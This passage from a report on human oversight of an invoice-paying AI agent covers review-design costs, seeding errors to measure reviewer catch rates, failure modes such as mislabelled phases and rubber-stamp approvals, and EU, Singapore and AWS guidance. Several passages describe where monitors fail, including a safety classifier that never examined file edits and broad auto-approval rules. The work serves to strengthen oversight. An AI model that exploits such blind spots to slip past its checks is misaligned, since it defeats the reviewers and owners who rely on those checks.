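Most of its advantage comes from the 20 sampled invoices. If the approval screens caught nothing, the total would rise to $396, which is still the lowest of the three. End review uses the same sample and finds the same faults, but by then half of the money can't be recovered.

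### Where the ranking changes

| What changes | No human review | Uniform approval | End review | Phase-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $550 | $491 | $477 | **$296** |
| The clerk catches 60% under uniform approval | $550 | **$238** | $477 | $296 |
| The clerk recognises 10% of faults in the sample and catches 15% of dangerous actions on the screens | $550 | **$491** | $547 | $505 |
| Dangerous actions are impossible and the company can recover all the money from faults it finds | $350 | $319 | **$180** | $196 |
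| Every fault is a tenth as common | **$55** | $66 | $69 | $66 |

Uniform approval becomes cheaper than the phase-targeted design once the clerk catches about half of all faults, if everything else stays the same. People in Yan's experiment caught more than half, but many of the requests they reviewed deserved refusal. The case for targeting therefore depends on people catching a much smaller share of faults when danger is rare, as the testers' results suggest.

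The third row shows the risk of carrying out the targeted design badly. If the clerk barely looks at the sample, the company still bears most of the cost but gets little of the benefit.

If the error rate falls to about a seventh of the assumed one, the phase-targeted design costs as much as having no human review. Even at a tenth of the assumed rate, though, the two approval screens cost $7 and save $10, while the sample costs $20 and saves about $19. The company should therefore drop the sample first and keep the screens. If the possible loss were larger, the screens would be worth keeping at even lower error rates.

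### Seeding errors before the agent goes live

These figures are only as good as the catch rates behind them, and a company can measure its own. It can build practice runs from old invoices and put known errors into each phase:

- In the plan, remove the condition that goods must have arrived.
- In the matching, swap two digits or use another supplier's delivery note.
- In the payment batch, change an account number.
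- At a handoff, delete the restriction on foreign bills.
- In the final report, count a payment that the bank rejected.

Two of these are omissions, which test designers can easily forget. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewers. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, so a test made up only of wrong numbers could give a misleadingly good result.

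The errors should also range from subtle to obvious. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system found more of the obvious errors than the subtle ones, and one found 53% of numerical errors but only 9% of citation errors. People vary too, from 8% to 75% in the programming tasks. An average over different kinds of error can hide a phase in which the clerk catches almost nothing.

### How many errors a test needs

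Suppose the company wants to know whether its clerk's catch rate is nearer 15% or 50%. With 18 seeded errors, it can treat six or more catches as a pass. The chance that a clerk with a true rate of 15% passes by luck is:

P(6 or more of 18) = Σ C(18, *x*) × 0.15^*x* × 0.85^(18−*x*) = 4.2%

The sum runs from *x* = 6 to 18. A clerk with a true rate of 50% fails 4.8% of the time. Eighteen errors is the smallest number that keeps both risks below 5%, assuming the errors are about equally hard and the clerk's answers are independent. A clerk with a true rate of 30% is almost as likely to pass as to fail, so the test can separate poor reviewers from decent ones but can't make much finer distinctions.

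Comparing two approval screens takes more seeded errors. If reviewers catch 15% of them with one screen and 50% with the other, the company needs about 27 seeded errors per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

These numbers apply to each phase separately. Placing the errors closer together would save time but distort the result, because people refuse more often when they expect frequent danger. If one request in 20 contains an error, testing 18 errors takes 360 decisions. At 33 seconds each, that is 3.3 hours, or $132 of the clerk's time, preferably spread over several days. Errors are probably rarer than one in 20 in the clerk's real work, so the test is likely to overstate how often the clerk would catch them.

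The 342 clean requests measure false alarms. The automatic judge in *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday digital work, detected 428 of 472 seeded failures (91%) but flagged 14 of 120 unaltered answers. If three of a month's 300 invoices were faulty, a judge with the same error rates would probably flag all three, along with about 35 correct ones.

Measuring decline over a session is harder. To confirm a fall from 17% to 5%, like the one among Anthropic's testers, a company would need more than 100 seeded errors early in the session and as many late in it. Decision time is a warning sign that is easier to measure. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairs. Participants' confidence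 would not have been a useful warning sign, because in 34 of 43 failures they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Testing while the agent is in use

The company can keep seeding occasional errors in real batches, provided the harness removes each one before payment, whatever the clerk decides. The clerk should know that some batches contain seeded errors, but not which ones.

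Telling the clerk the results may help. After participants in the programming experiment saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for part of the rise. The effect of a single visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so this result supports little more than spreading seeded errors over the year.

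IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Both measures are easy to collect, and a sudden change in either is worth investigating, but neither can replace testing reviewers with seeded errors.

The company also has to look for harm that got past every check, using sources outside the oversight design such as supplier complaints, bank disputes, audit findings and restored backups. For each case, someone should work out which check ought to have stopped it. Often that check was a person's review. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 incidents, usually because the user had turned on automatic approval. A year of monthly runs without known harm is weak evidence of safety, because the true rate of harmful runs could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

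Every seeded error should go to both the clerk and an automatic reviewer, to show which errors only one of them catches. Among Anthropic's testers, human review caught almost nothing that the classifier missed. Combining different automatic reviewers can add more. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 errors and all the systems together found 93, though the test didn't measure false alarms.

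An automatic reviewer also needs access to the evidence. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial drafts for a single wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts and all of them when it could look up nine. If the invoice company's reviewer performs badly, giving it the delivery notes may help more than replacing the model.

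Some seeded errors should stay secret from whoever tunes the reviewer, to test whether improvements carry over to new errors. Anthropic improved its classifier using one set of attacks while Apollo Research, a safety company, kept another set hidden. On the hidden set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught.

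### How phase-targeted designs fail

| Failure | In the invoice task | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled phase | The harness treats a change to a supplier's account number as a reversible edit | Harm traces back to steps that never produced a request |
| Harm between checkpoints | Small payments to one supplier add up | The totals at one checkpoint don't follow from the last one plus the approved changes |
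| Reviewer without context | The clerk sees a total but not the delivery notes | The clerk approves without opening the evidence and can't say what changed |
| Too many critical actions | Every incident adds another checkpoint | Requests per run rise while time per decision falls |
| Responsibility without authority | The clerk may refuse the batch, but the manager wants it paid today | The clerk notices seeded errors and approves them anyway, or managers overturn refusals |

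Wrong labels are the most dangerous of these because nobody sees the mislabeled step. When Ji and colleagues tested Claude Code's automatic mode, they traced much of its high miss rate to file edits, which the classifier never examined. Users also create similar gaps. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had rules that let the agent run any script in a language such as Python without asking, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

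People may not agree on the labels either. Turan had a language model label 125 coding actions in the roles of three reviewers. It labeled 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one. Human reviewers might differ less or more, but a company should have at least two people label its actions separately and discuss the disagreements. It should also review a few randomly chosen steps labeled safe each month, since nothing else in the design would expose a bad label.

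Reviewers who lack context can still appear attentive. In 65 of the 71 cases with a hidden defect, the programming participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. But in 23 cases the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One participant said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", and accepted the code after running the tests. Similarly, the clerk could confirm that the payment list adds up without asking whether the goods arrived.

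A careful company is most likely to err by classifying too many actions as critical, because it looks responsible to add a checkpoint after an incident and reckless to remove one. A fixed limit on the clerk's minutes per run would help, because anyone who wanted a new check would have to say which existing one it should replace.

The clerk might spot a changed account number but approve the batch anyway because payment is due. From the catch rate alone, the company could mistake this for inattention and respond with more training, which wouldn't fix a lack of authority. The company should ask the clerk about missed seeded errors afterwards, and put in writing that the clerk may hold a batch without a manager's consent.

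### What the law requires and what guidance recommends

The EU AI Act is the only binding text considered here. *Article 14*, in the consolidated version on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

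Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every action, and it does not specify which phases to check. Its one fixed checkpoint applies to certain systems that identify people from biometric data. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A design that targets oversight at particular phases could therefore comply, but a poor design could also comply on paper because the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

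Under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, these duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

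The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't among the uses in Annex III. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says classification depends on a system's purpose and actual use, and contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. A company that gave its invoice agent a task like ranking applicants would need to classify it again.

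According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a company that uses a high-risk system must itself assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP warns that an organisation chart isn't enough to show this. Results from seeded tests and a written right to hold payments would be better evidence, and they would also help with two of the failures in the table above.

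*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the government's announcement from MDDI, describes the framework as guidance. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and wherever users set their own limits. It also recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, regular audits of the reviewers, and denying an action by default when no supervisor can be reached.

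One of IMDA's case studies resembles the invoice task. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details. The director can make the main decision before the run because a payroll total is predictable. The total of a month's supplier invoices is less predictable, so the invoice clerk also approves the actual list.

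The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a non-binding statement by researchers, companies and officials about priorities and emerging practice, recommends human decisions at defined points. It also supports relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. That is sensible for the matching steps, where a company can gather thousands of checked examples. The payment batch provides only 12 examples a year, so the company would have to rely on practice runs or keep the approval requirement.

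Cloud providers give more detailed advice. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, tells customers to sort actions into risk levels, show reviewers the likely consequences, block an action if no reviewer answers in time, and log who decided what and when. It recommends that fixed rules make the final decision on an action's risk level, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead a language model that sorts its actions. The invoice design follows this for payments and deletions.

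The design departs from AWS's guidance on one point, by letting the agent change the working copy without approval. AWS suggests that a person approve even low-risk changes to data, while the agent can read freely. Following that literally for the working copy would bring back up to 50 requests about a file that anyone can delete and recreate. AWS also warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, so the company could reasonably treat the working copy as an exception, as long as it tests that the agent can't reach the live accounts from there.
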